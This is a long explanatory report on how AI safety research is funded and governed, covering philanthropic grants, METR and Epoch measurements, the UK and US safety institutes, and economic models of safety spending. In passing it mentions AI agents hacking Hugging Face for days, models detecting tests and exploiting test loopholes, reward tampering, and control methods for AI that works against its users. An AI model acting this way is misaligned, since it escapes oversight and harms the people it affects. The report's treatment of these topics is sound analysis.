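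About 300 teams applied, asking for nearly $100 million. The institute chose 37 of them and planned to award about $7 million, according to *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015). Three projects studied how AI could learn what people want by watching what they do. Others dealt with explaining an AI's decisions to people, with jobs, and with human control of weapons. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist, wanted AI systems to recognise situations their designers had not foreseen and act cautiously in them.

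The awards varied greatly in size. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom*, lists $1.5 million for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI policy, more than a fifth of the total. AI Impacts, a small project that studied how fast AI was likely to progress, received $49,310. Grace (2015) explained in *New funding for AI Impacts* that this grant and a smaller one paid for one part-time researcher for about a year.

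Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 of the money. Musk had limited his share of this round to $6 million and wanted it spent evenly over three years, which would have made it hard to pay for shorter projects without Open Philanthropy's contribution. Open Philanthropy also did not want good academics to be rejected in the field's first competition and lose interest.

The institute told finalists in the competition that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and it capped universities' overhead charges at 15%. Some applicants from leading institutions dropped out between rounds despite having strong proposals. Open Philanthropy suspected that the small budgets were partly responsible. It also noticed that deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on data, was under-represented among the winners. This gap now looks like the competition's main weakness, because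 the chatbots and agents that people worry about today are built with deep learning.

Open Philanthropy admitted that the research might be useless and that nobody would know for years. One grant recipient, Paul Christiano, later helped develop a way to train AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour. Companies now use versions of it to make chatbots follow instructions. Nobody can say how much the grant contributed, since Christiano did this work at OpenAI. The method also made chatbots far more useful and therefore more profitable, so people who want AI to advance more slowly may not count it as a gain for safety.

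### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Most of the money Open Philanthropy gave away came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation made AI risk a major priority in 2016. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017), Daniel Dewey introduced himself as the programme officer in charge of the subject. He had left by 2022, when the foundation gave him $175,000 to write about AI risk and propose experiments (Open Philanthropy, *Daniel Dewey AI Alignment Projects*, 2022).

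The foundation judged causes by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. A cause is tractable if researchers have some way to attack the problem. Importance and tractability are close to Dewey's tests. Neglectedness, which Dewey's tests don't include, is how little other people are spending on a cause. It matters because the first grants in a field can pay for the best ideas, leaving weaker ones for later grants.

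Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance that AI would change the world as much as the industrial revolution within 20 years. His biggest doubt was about tractability, because he had thought future AI would be so different from the systems of 2016 that research on those systems would be irrelevant. He changed his mind partly because AI might arrive sooner than that argument assumed, and partly because researchers had shown him problems they could already work on. One was that a system that learns from rewards might tamper with the signal that delivers them.

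A cause can also be neglected for good reasons, so this test cannot justify a grant without the other two. It also needs regular updating as funding grows. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, had given the field $330 million by 2023, according to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts the funder's commitments to technical AI safety, security and training at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In 2026 it was on track to commit more than $1 billion, and it committed $352 million in August alone, about as much as in all of 2025.

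The foundation now says it is short of staff and the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. An extra dollar therefore probably does less good than it did in 2015, unless it is spent on recruiting and training new researchers.

### Resolution

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving made its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million to a nonprofit called Resolution. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reported that the organisation had been set up a month earlier. Geoffrey Irving, previously chief scientist of the British government's AI Security Institute, leads it. The grant is almost as large as the total Coefficient Giving committed to the field in 2024.

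For its alignment research, Resolution plans to use AI to speed up theoretical work and to run small and medium-sized experiments, but not to train large models itself. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that the money will help it move towards alignment that people can be more confident in, or find evidence of why alignment is hard. It prefers theory partly because there are more ways to check theoretical results. A mathematician can find the mistake in a bad proof, whereas an AI system can score better on a safety test without being any safer.

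But a correct proof about AI is useful only to the extent that its assumptions hold. In the reactor studies of the 1970s, correct arithmetic could give the wrong answer if backup systems did not fail independently. Resolution's experiments may help show whether its theorems apply to real systems.

Resolution is guaranteed $108 million. The other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs, not on what it discovers. This is sensible if the most useful result might be a proof that some popular approach cannot work. Charles Keeling's sponsors once wanted two discoveries a year from his carbon dioxide record, and a similar condition here would push researchers towards easy positive results. But a funder that does not pay by results needs another way to notice when the work is going badly, and neither announcement describes one.

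The process took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation of the grant. Coefficient Giving approved another grant, an initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute, 12 days after first speaking to him. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. This speed is valuable if powerful AI might arrive within a few years, but fewer people have a chance to spot a mistake.

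### Measuring how fast AI improves

Dewey wanted to know whether AI would improve gradually or in sudden jumps. In 2015 AI Impacts had one part-time researcher for questions like this. Epoch AI, a research group founded in 2022, now has a three-year, $68 million grant from Coefficient Giving, more than double what the foundation gave it in the previous four years. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Ajeya Cotra*, Coefficient Giving also ran a $25 million programme to develop tests of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves.

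The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI. METR depends on donations, including about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which brings together several philanthropists. It does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but they have given it free access to their models and computing.

METR first times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. A simple version of the curve that METR fits to the results is

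chance of success = h ÷ (h + t)

where h is the model's horizon and t is how long the task takes a person. A model with a horizon of 60 minutes would complete half of the 60-minute tasks, 80% of the 15-minute tasks and 20% of the 4-hour tasks. The model itself may take much more or much less time than a person. A horizon of an hour also does not mean that AI can do any hour of somebody's job, because METR's tasks have clear instructions and a computer can usually score the result.

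In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR put the horizon at about 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025. A correction in March lowered the recent values by up to 20%. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

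METR can only find the point where a model fails half the time if the model fails often enough. Suppose the ten hardest tasks in the set each take people 20 hours. If a model completes six of them, the formula gives a horizon of 30 hours. If it completes eight, the horizon is 80 hours, and if it completes all ten, the formula gives no upper limit. Luck on a few tasks can therefore more than double the estimate. METR needs longer tasks, but they are expensive because it has to pay skilled people to spend days or weeks on each one. It also needs to test some of the same models on both the old and new tasks, much as Keeling compared each new cylinder of reference gas with an older one. Otherwise, it will not know whether a change in the trend comes from the models or from the tasks.

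Epoch partly avoids this problem by combining many tests into one index, so that harder tests can replace the ones that models have mastered. It found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score had risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than before. The answer to Dewey's question so far is that AI has improved quickly and at an increasing rate, without one sudden jump. But one of his reasons for expecting a jump was that AI might take over AI research, and a trend line cannot rule that out because it would show the change only after it had begun.

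### Too few donors

Campos and Schiff argue that relying on a few wealthy donors exposes the whole field to whatever happens to those donors. Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation became a large funder of AI safety within months, but it could no longer pay many of the grants it had promised after the cryptocurrency exchange that had made him rich collapsed in 2022. Nuclear researchers experienced something similar but milder when the MacArthur Foundation left their field.

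The main donor largely accepts this criticism. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Open Philanthropy acknowledged that funding was concentrated in itself and its largest partner, and asked other donors to correct its blind spots. For example, it had been slow to see that better AI was making technical safety research more productive, and was having to catch up. It also said that many of its best grantees wanted less than half of their money to come from any one source, but less than a year later Resolution began with Coefficient Giving as its only funder.

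New donors have been slow to change the balance. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that by November 2025 outsiders had given more than $300 million on the foundation's advice, most of it to global health. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, pays for a separate fund with different priorities, including speed limits and off-switches for AI, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. Another fund, announced in 2026, got its first money from several sources, including Tallinn and Moskovitz. An additional fund can bring new judgement about which projects to support, but it does little to protect grantees if the same people pay for it.

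### Friends, grantees and AI companies

Campos and Schiff also repeat a complaint by the scholars Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson that AI safety is a "near-monoculture". Many donors and researchers come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and they share its habits of argument. If they share a mistake, peer review within the group is unlikely to catch it.

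Berger and Oehlsen reply in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that the foundation supports people who disagree with it and with each other. It has funded one group that found chatbots could help untrained people develop new pathogens and another that found they added little to the risk of a biological attack. It also gave the top prize in its essay contest to a paper that strongly challenged its views on AI risk. Few government agencies in earlier decades did as much to invite criticism, but these examples all concern how large a particular danger is. A researcher who thinks that bias and surveillance by existing AI matter more than future catastrophes disagrees with the foundation about what to study, and is much less likely to get a grant.

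The ties to AI companies are a more serious problem. Dario Amodei advised Open Philanthropy on the 2015 proposals, later led safety research at OpenAI, and then co-founded its competitor Anthropic. Moskovitz and Tallinn were both early investors in Anthropic. These ties have affected even the measurement of AI progress. OpenAI paid Epoch to create FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of them. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not learn this until OpenAI had announced a record score. Epoch apologised for not having been more open.

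The longest argument is about $30 million that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, starting in 2017. Critics say the grant helped a company that went on to speed up the race to build powerful AI. Defenders answer that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, so the grant hardly changed the pace of AI, and that it gave the foundation some influence over safety. These two claims are in some tension, because money that is easy to replace does not usually buy much influence, though Karnofsky did get a seat on OpenAI's board. Nobody can know what would have happened without the grant, and Campos and Schiff point out that the whole field has this problem. A donor who wants to prevent a unique catastrophe can't measure progress the way an environmental group can measure whether a river has become cleaner.

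More money may make the ties closer. Resolution expects an "enormous influx" of donations from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic sells shares to the public. That would reduce the field's dependence on Moskovitz, but many of the new donors would owe their wealth to the companies whose products the researchers are meant to examine. Some AI staff who own shares may want tough scrutiny. Even so, a grantee would be safer with written protection for its right to publish and enough other funding to survive a quarrel with a donor.

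### From private research to public decisions

Nobody has the right to make a government respond to foundation-funded research, such as the work of Epoch or Resolution. By contrast, Congress had ordered the acid rain programme to report to it, and environmental groups could sue when the government missed the deadline for a climate assessment.

Some of this foundation-funded work has reached governments. Open Philanthropy paid for Cybench, which tests whether AI can carry out cyberattacks, and supported LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests. It says that national AI safety institutes have adopted both. The British government has cited Epoch's figures. Redwood Research, another grantee, developed methods for using AI safely even when it may be working against its users, and the AI Security Institute has taken up that research. These examples suggest that officials use the results, but they do not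 show that the results changed any decisions.

A California law provides better evidence. METR had encouraged AI companies to say in advance which dangerous abilities they would test for and what they would do if they found them. Several companies adopted such policies voluntarily, and in 2025 California passed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish theirs. Legislators might have passed something similar without METR, but the idea was already available when they wrote the law.

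Private researchers are weakest where they need information that companies would rather withhold. In 2026, after OpenAI's agents had spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Redwood's chief scientist helped conduct an independent investigation. Outsiders could examine the agents' records because OpenAI let them. A foundation can pay for more investigators, and some donors now contribute to joint funds led by governments, but only a government can require a company to open its records.

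## 2023 to today: governments pay for research on AI risk

Governments began to spend substantial amounts on AI risk in 2023, when Britain held an international summit at Bletchley Park and founded what is now the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI tests new AI models, awards grants to outside researchers, and helps run an international assessment of the evidence. Its American counterpart mainly tests models and has about an eighth of AISI's funding.

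Officials learn about one model from a test, and the results go out of date when the company releases the next one. Research may produce methods that also work on later models, but it can take years and may fail.

### The first grants

One of AISI's early grant programmes dealt with the places where people use AI, such as hospitals and courts. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*, more than 150 outside reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82. An expert panel then judged these on merit and likely impact, and AISI picked 20. Each could receive up to £200,000, so the round cost at most £4 million. One winner, at the University of Nottingham, is working out how organisations can investigate AI incidents and learn from them, much as Ritterson and Casagrande wanted laboratories to do with accidents. According to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund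 launched for AI security research*, AISI also opened a £5 million fund for research on AI misuse and the protection of critical systems, with the same limit per project.

Other countries made small grants too. The US National Science Foundation began a programme in 2023 on the safety of systems that learn from data. Canada supports research through its AI safety institute and CIFAR, a national research organisation. Two Canadian projects will each receive $165,000 for a year, with an option to extend for a second year, according to Amii (2026), an institute in Alberta.

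One of them, led by Bei Jiang, is about failures so rare that ordinary testing misses them. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 conversations. A tester who tries 10,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of seeing no dangerous answers, but a service that handles 10 million conversations a day would give about 100 of them daily. Jiang plans to use statistical tools from other fields that study rare events. The engineers who estimated the risk of reactor meltdowns in the 1970s had the same difficulty.

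ARIA, the British agency that also pays for research on cooling the climate, made a larger and riskier investment. Its Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million to develop mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, these guarantees require a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a specification of what must and must not happen there, and a "proof certificate", an argument that a computer can check quickly. For a power grid, the certificate might show that the control software will never overload a line as long as demand stays within stated limits.

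People would not have to trust or understand the AI that designed the controller, because a much simpler program could check its proof. But the proof applies only to the model of the grid, and a real grid can behave in ways the model leaves out. ARIA has closed several of the programme's theory projects and continued others. It is now taking applications for a cybersecurity track, which is a sensible place to start because software is easier to describe exactly than most of the physical world.

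### The Alignment Project

In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research. It started with £15 million and had £27 million by February 2026, when AISI announced the first 60 grants. These were chosen from more than 800 applications and went to researchers working in eight countries. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000, judging by the totals in AISI's *The Alignment Project*. AISI could also offer researchers cloud computing and help from its alignment team, which advised on both the design of projects and the work itself.

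The project looked beyond the usual AI laboratories to researchers in economics, game theory, cognitive science, cryptography and the theory of computation. Cryptographers, for example, know how someone with little computing power can check a claim made by a party that has far more and may be lying. People overseeing an AI system more capable than themselves will be in much the same position. Shafi Goldwasser, who helped invent these methods in the 1980s, is on the project's advisory board.

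OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund's total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, and several charities and public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia also support the fund. OpenAI said that its money would not influence the choice of projects, and that independent teams can pursue ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organisation's roadmap" (Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*).

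This is a good reason to pay for outside research, and pooling the money is much safer than letting a company pick its own grantees. But companies can influence a fund through people as well as money. The advisory board includes Zico Kolter, who joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and a scientist at Google DeepMind. Excluding everyone with such ties would leave few people who know the subject well, so the best protection is to make members stand aside when a proposal affects their company.

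In February the UK government said that a second round would open in the summer. By August the UK AI Security Institute had closed applications and was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to offer other academic grants. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had by then left to run Resolution, whose first philanthropic grant was more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project. His departure and the change of plan may be unconnected. A government that wants to build a field has to keep its timetable, because a mathematician or economist who moved into alignment because of the first round needs to know whether there will be another.

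### Budgets in late 2026

Before the autumn, DSIT, the department that runs AISI, had planned to give the institute £60 million a year, or £240 million over the four years to 2030. On 24 October the government announced another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If that money covers the same four years, it will raise the budget by half. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies had shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

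The package also included £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats. Early detection is useful whether an outbreak comes from an animal, a laboratory or a terrorist attack. But the lab's stated purpose does not include measuring how much AI helps people to make a pathogen, which the trial with 153 novices did not settle.

The American centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 8 November 2026) put its funding at $10 million a year. The government fired one director within days of hiring him in April, and his successor resigned after a few months. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular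 AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials there could change or withhold findings to please the industry, while others think the connection could bring the centre more influence and money. The centre may get a larger budget, but a hospital deciding whether to rely on a model cannot use unpublished test results, and outsiders cannot check them.

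Congress has considered paying for more. In June the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would give the centre a permanent legal basis and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million. He then withdrew it, admitting that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. The bill would only authorise the spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

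The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the new Congress meets in January. Democrats won both chambers in November, so Obernolte will then be in the minority. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported on 1 December that House members from both parties had formed a caucus on AI safety. Lori Trahan, a Democrat who wrote a wider AI bill with Obernolte, was revising that bill and might go ahead without him.

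### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at the Bletchley summit also commissioned an assessment, the *International AI Safety Report*. Like the IPCC's reports on climate, it reviews existing research and makes no policy recommendations. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February 2026, thirteen months after the first. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, and over 100 experts contributed in all.

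The governments could comment on the draft, but the independent writers had full control of the text. This procedure is quicker than the IPCC's, but a government can disown the conclusions more easily. Britain has more influence than the other governments because its AISI supplies part of the secretariat.

The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma". Officials who act too early may lock in rules that do not work, and officials who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. A yearly report can shorten the wait, though a year is a long time in AI. The first edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, while the second is limited to risks from the most advanced systems. An official who wants to compare all the harms from AI therefore needs other sources.

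One of its findings is that AI models have become better at telling a test from real use, and at exploiting loopholes in tests, so developers and officials may miss a dangerous ability before release. To fix this, AISI would have to spend part of any budget increase on research into better tests, not just on running more of the same ones.

### Choosing topics by agreement

Over a hundred researchers, officials and company staff from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025 to agree on what AI safety research should cover. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) was the result. A committee of eight drafted a list of topics from the first *International AI Safety Report* and earlier research agendas, and sent it to everyone attending. The committee revised the draft after several rounds of comments and kept the points on which most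 people agreed.

The list covered three areas of technical research, and left out policy: assessing the risks of a system, building systems that are safe to begin with, and controlling them once they are in use. The group also looked for work that rivals could share with little harm to their own interests, as Boeing and Airbus share information about aviation safety. Such sharing matters because the participants included American and Chinese institutions.

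After a second meeting in May 2026, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) updated the list in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. They made society's resilience to AI failures and misuse a fourth part, because prevention was not stopping all incidents. Their new priorities included tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and ways to check AI systems that companies use to supervise other AI. They also wanted safeguards for models that anyone can download and modify, which they estimated were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models.

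The process is good at finding widely acceptable topics but bad at ranking them. People at such a meeting have little reason to oppose a colleague's topic, so the list grows, and it includes no cost estimates. The National Academies had the same trouble with their "daunting" list of research on nuclear war. The 2026 list is more useful where it identifies problems that are not mainly due to a lack of research. For AI-generated images of child abuse, the science is fairly mature, and the field mostly lacks common standards and companies willing to adopt them. A funder who pays for a better detection method may therefore find that nobody uses it.

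### Choosing topics by score

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, tried to produce a ranking. They divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and asked experts to rate the ones they knew. An area was important if solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. It was tractable if another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Experts marked their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5, and the survey team multiplied the average scores:

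promise = importance × tractability

The first four rows below show the areas that ranked highest. The last row shows the area with the widest gap between importance and tractability. Numbers in brackets are how many experts gave each rating.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
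| Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Controlling who and what can access a model | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |

The exact order means very little. The team invited 515 researchers and 53 took part, and only three of them rated the importance of forecasting. If one of those three had chosen "agree" instead of "strongly agree", forecasting would have dropped from first place to third. The scores also measure agreement, so two areas can both score 5 for importance even if one would prevent a hundred times as much harm as the other. And people rated subjects in which they had expertise, so some were probably rating their own field.

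The broader pattern is more reliable. Practical tests and monitoring scored well and included the areas on which experts agreed most. General theory about how machine learning works scored badly. Security engineering, such as protecting a model from theft, often scored high on importance but low on tractability, because $10 million and two years are not enough for it. This result is useful to governments, which can spend more and wait longer than most charities. Britain's extra £120 million could pay for such work, although CAISSI's whole annual budget could not.

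The Alignment Project went against the survey by putting a good deal of its money into theory. Two of the established theoretical approaches to supervising very capable AI scored at least 4 for importance but only about 3.2 for tractability. The choice is still defensible. A two-year test counts against any idea that needs ten years, and if practical methods fail on future systems, somebody will need an alternative. But a funder that makes this choice should expect many projects to produce nothing useful.

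### Who should pay?

The case for grants is that safety research is often a public good. A method for detecting abilities that a model hides, for example, would be useful to every developer and regulator. Companies may also prefer not to know everything their models can do. According to O'Brien and colleagues, a developer can have an incentive to understate its model's abilities in order to meet regulatory standards.

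The opposing view is that taxpayers should not have to pay to make a rich company's product safe, just as they don't pay for a car's brakes. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and others called for developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. OpenAI promised in 2023 to give 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superhuman AI. It disbanded the team responsible less than a year later, so such promises probably need to be enforced by law.

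How much a law can achieve depends on who benefits from the research. Suppose a safety method would save its developer £2 million, prevent £10 million of harm that its product would do to the public, and prevent £20 million of harm from competitors' products. If the method costs £10 million, the company will not develop it to save £2 million. A law that makes the company pay for the harm it causes would raise its benefit to £12 million, and it would then fund the method itself. If the method costs £20 million, the company will not fund it even under that law, although the total benefit to society would be £32 million, so somebody has to collect money from the others who benefit.

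So developers should pay to fix the faults of their own products, and shared money should pay for methods that others will use. The shared money need not come from general taxation. Jones (2025) ends *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* by asking whether governments should tax the chips that run AI and spend the revenue on safety research. Companies would then pay for the research while somebody else chose the projects. But the tax would also fall on universities and hospitals whose AI endangers nobody.

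### What safety research costs a company's customers

If developers have to pay for safety research, people other than their shareholders may also bear the cost. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether a company that moves more computing power into safety research should take it from serving customers or from the research that makes its models more capable.

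In Gan's main scenario, capability research gets 50% of the computing power, customers get 45% and safety research gets 5%. The total doubles every six months, and after 18 months the company's AI surpasses the best human experts. Research advances at this pace:

pace = φ × √(research share × total computing power)

φ stands for how much the current AI speeds up research, and grows tenfold over the 18 months. Because of the square root, a cut in computing power slows research less than proportionally. Taking five percentage points from capability research would double the safety share and leave capability research with 90% of its computing power and about 95% of its speed. By this formula, the company would finish a little over two weeks late. Taking the five points from customers instead would cause no delay, but customers would lose a ninth of their computing power for the whole 18 months.

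Whether to take the safety money from customers or from capability research depends on how much computing power customers can use at the end, when capability research stops and frees half of the total. If they can use all of the freed half at once, their share jumps from 45% to 95%. Each month of delay then deprives them of a lot, so it is better to take the money from customers along the way. If they can't use any of it, delay does them little harm, and capability research should give up some of its share. The better choice switches when customers' final share is about 63.5%.

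The result also changes if research starts with more than about 64% of the computing power, because a company with that much can spare some without slowing down much. Gan notes that one leading company's 2026 accounts show at least 73% of its spending on computing power going to uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, capability research should be worthwhile even if customers could use all the computing power it freed.

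In the model, a modest sacrifice by customers, made mostly early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is smaller to begin with. These figures follow from assumed risks and are not forecasts. The model has one company and one regulator, and it represents competition from a rival only by limiting any delay to 12 months. In the main results, the regulator can tell safety research from capability research, which is often hard in practice. The model leaves out taxpayers and the other companies that could use the findings, so it cannot be used to judge whether public grants are worthwhile. It does show that a law requiring companies to spend more on safety would leave their customers with weaker service now or less capable AI models later.

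### How much should society spend?

Jones, an economist at Stanford, asked how much society should pay to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction. American agencies value preventing one death at around $10 million, so a person should be willing to pay about $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death. That is more than a year of GDP per head, and the calculation doesn't depend on concern for future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis alone justifies much more government spending to prevent catastrophes.

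The best amount to spend depends on how much the spending reduces the risk, as well as on willingness to pay. In his main case, Jones assumed a 1% risk of extinction, which would come after ten years. He also assumed that spending could remove at most half of that risk, and that spending one full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. On these assumptions, he found that the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade. He then ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, and in about a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it.

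The main result fails a simple check. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years comes to 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per American. In the model, this lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $33,000 per person, a quarter of the cost. The model appears to mismatch units, since it measures spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of life in multiples of one year's income. When both are measured on the same basis, the best amount to spend in the main case is zero. The average over the many runs has the same problem.

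The broader argument still holds if the risk is higher. With the units corrected and everything else unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4%. At a 5% risk, the best amount is roughly 8% of GDP a year. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. But nobody has measured how effective the spending would be, so that figure is an assumption. If spending were a fifth as effective as assumed, the best amount would be zero again, even at a 5% risk.

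The calculation is therefore a poor guide to the right budget. It also covers every way of reducing the risk, not only research. Still, the $10 million a year that CAISI receives seems too little for the country where most of the leading AI companies are based. One ten-thousandth of American GDP is almost $3 billion, or nearly 300 times as much. The better reason to increase the centre's budget is its backlog of specific work, including agreeing on a standard way to test AI agents, which does not yet exist.

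### Company models and computers

Financial dependence on companies is the easiest kind to reduce. If OpenAI withdrew its £5.6 million, the Alignment Project would lose about 12 average grants, and the British government could fund those grants with less than a tenth of AISI's yearly budget.

Computing power is harder to replace. Many experiments need more of it than a university can afford, and Amazon's cloud business is among the Alignment Project's supporters. In June the House science committee voted 29–0 for a second bill by Obernolte, which would make permanent a national programme that gives researchers access to computers and data. Roll Call reported that he was worried advanced research "might only be done behind closed doors by large companies". A public programme can help academics study models of moderate size and those that anyone can download, which already account for many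 of the misuse incidents. It is unlikely to buy enough computers to train models as large as the companies' own.

Governments depend on companies most for access to the models. AISI can test leading models before release because it has priority access to them. Independent evaluation firms are in a weaker position because, as the Associated Press noted, companies can limit what the firms see or stop using them. A tester that relies on a company's goodwill has a reason to soften its criticism of the company's products, even if it has a large grant from the Treasury.

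A law could give public testers the right to examine the most capable models before release and to publish their findings, except for details that would help an attacker. Companies would object that testers might leak trade secrets. That risk justifies strict security, but it doesn't justify letting companies decide whether to grant access. Regulators already inspect the products of aircraft makers and drug companies, which also have secrets. For the tests to be independent, CAISI's staff would also need protection from both the companies and the White House. Congress could provide some of it by setting a deadline for publishing each result.
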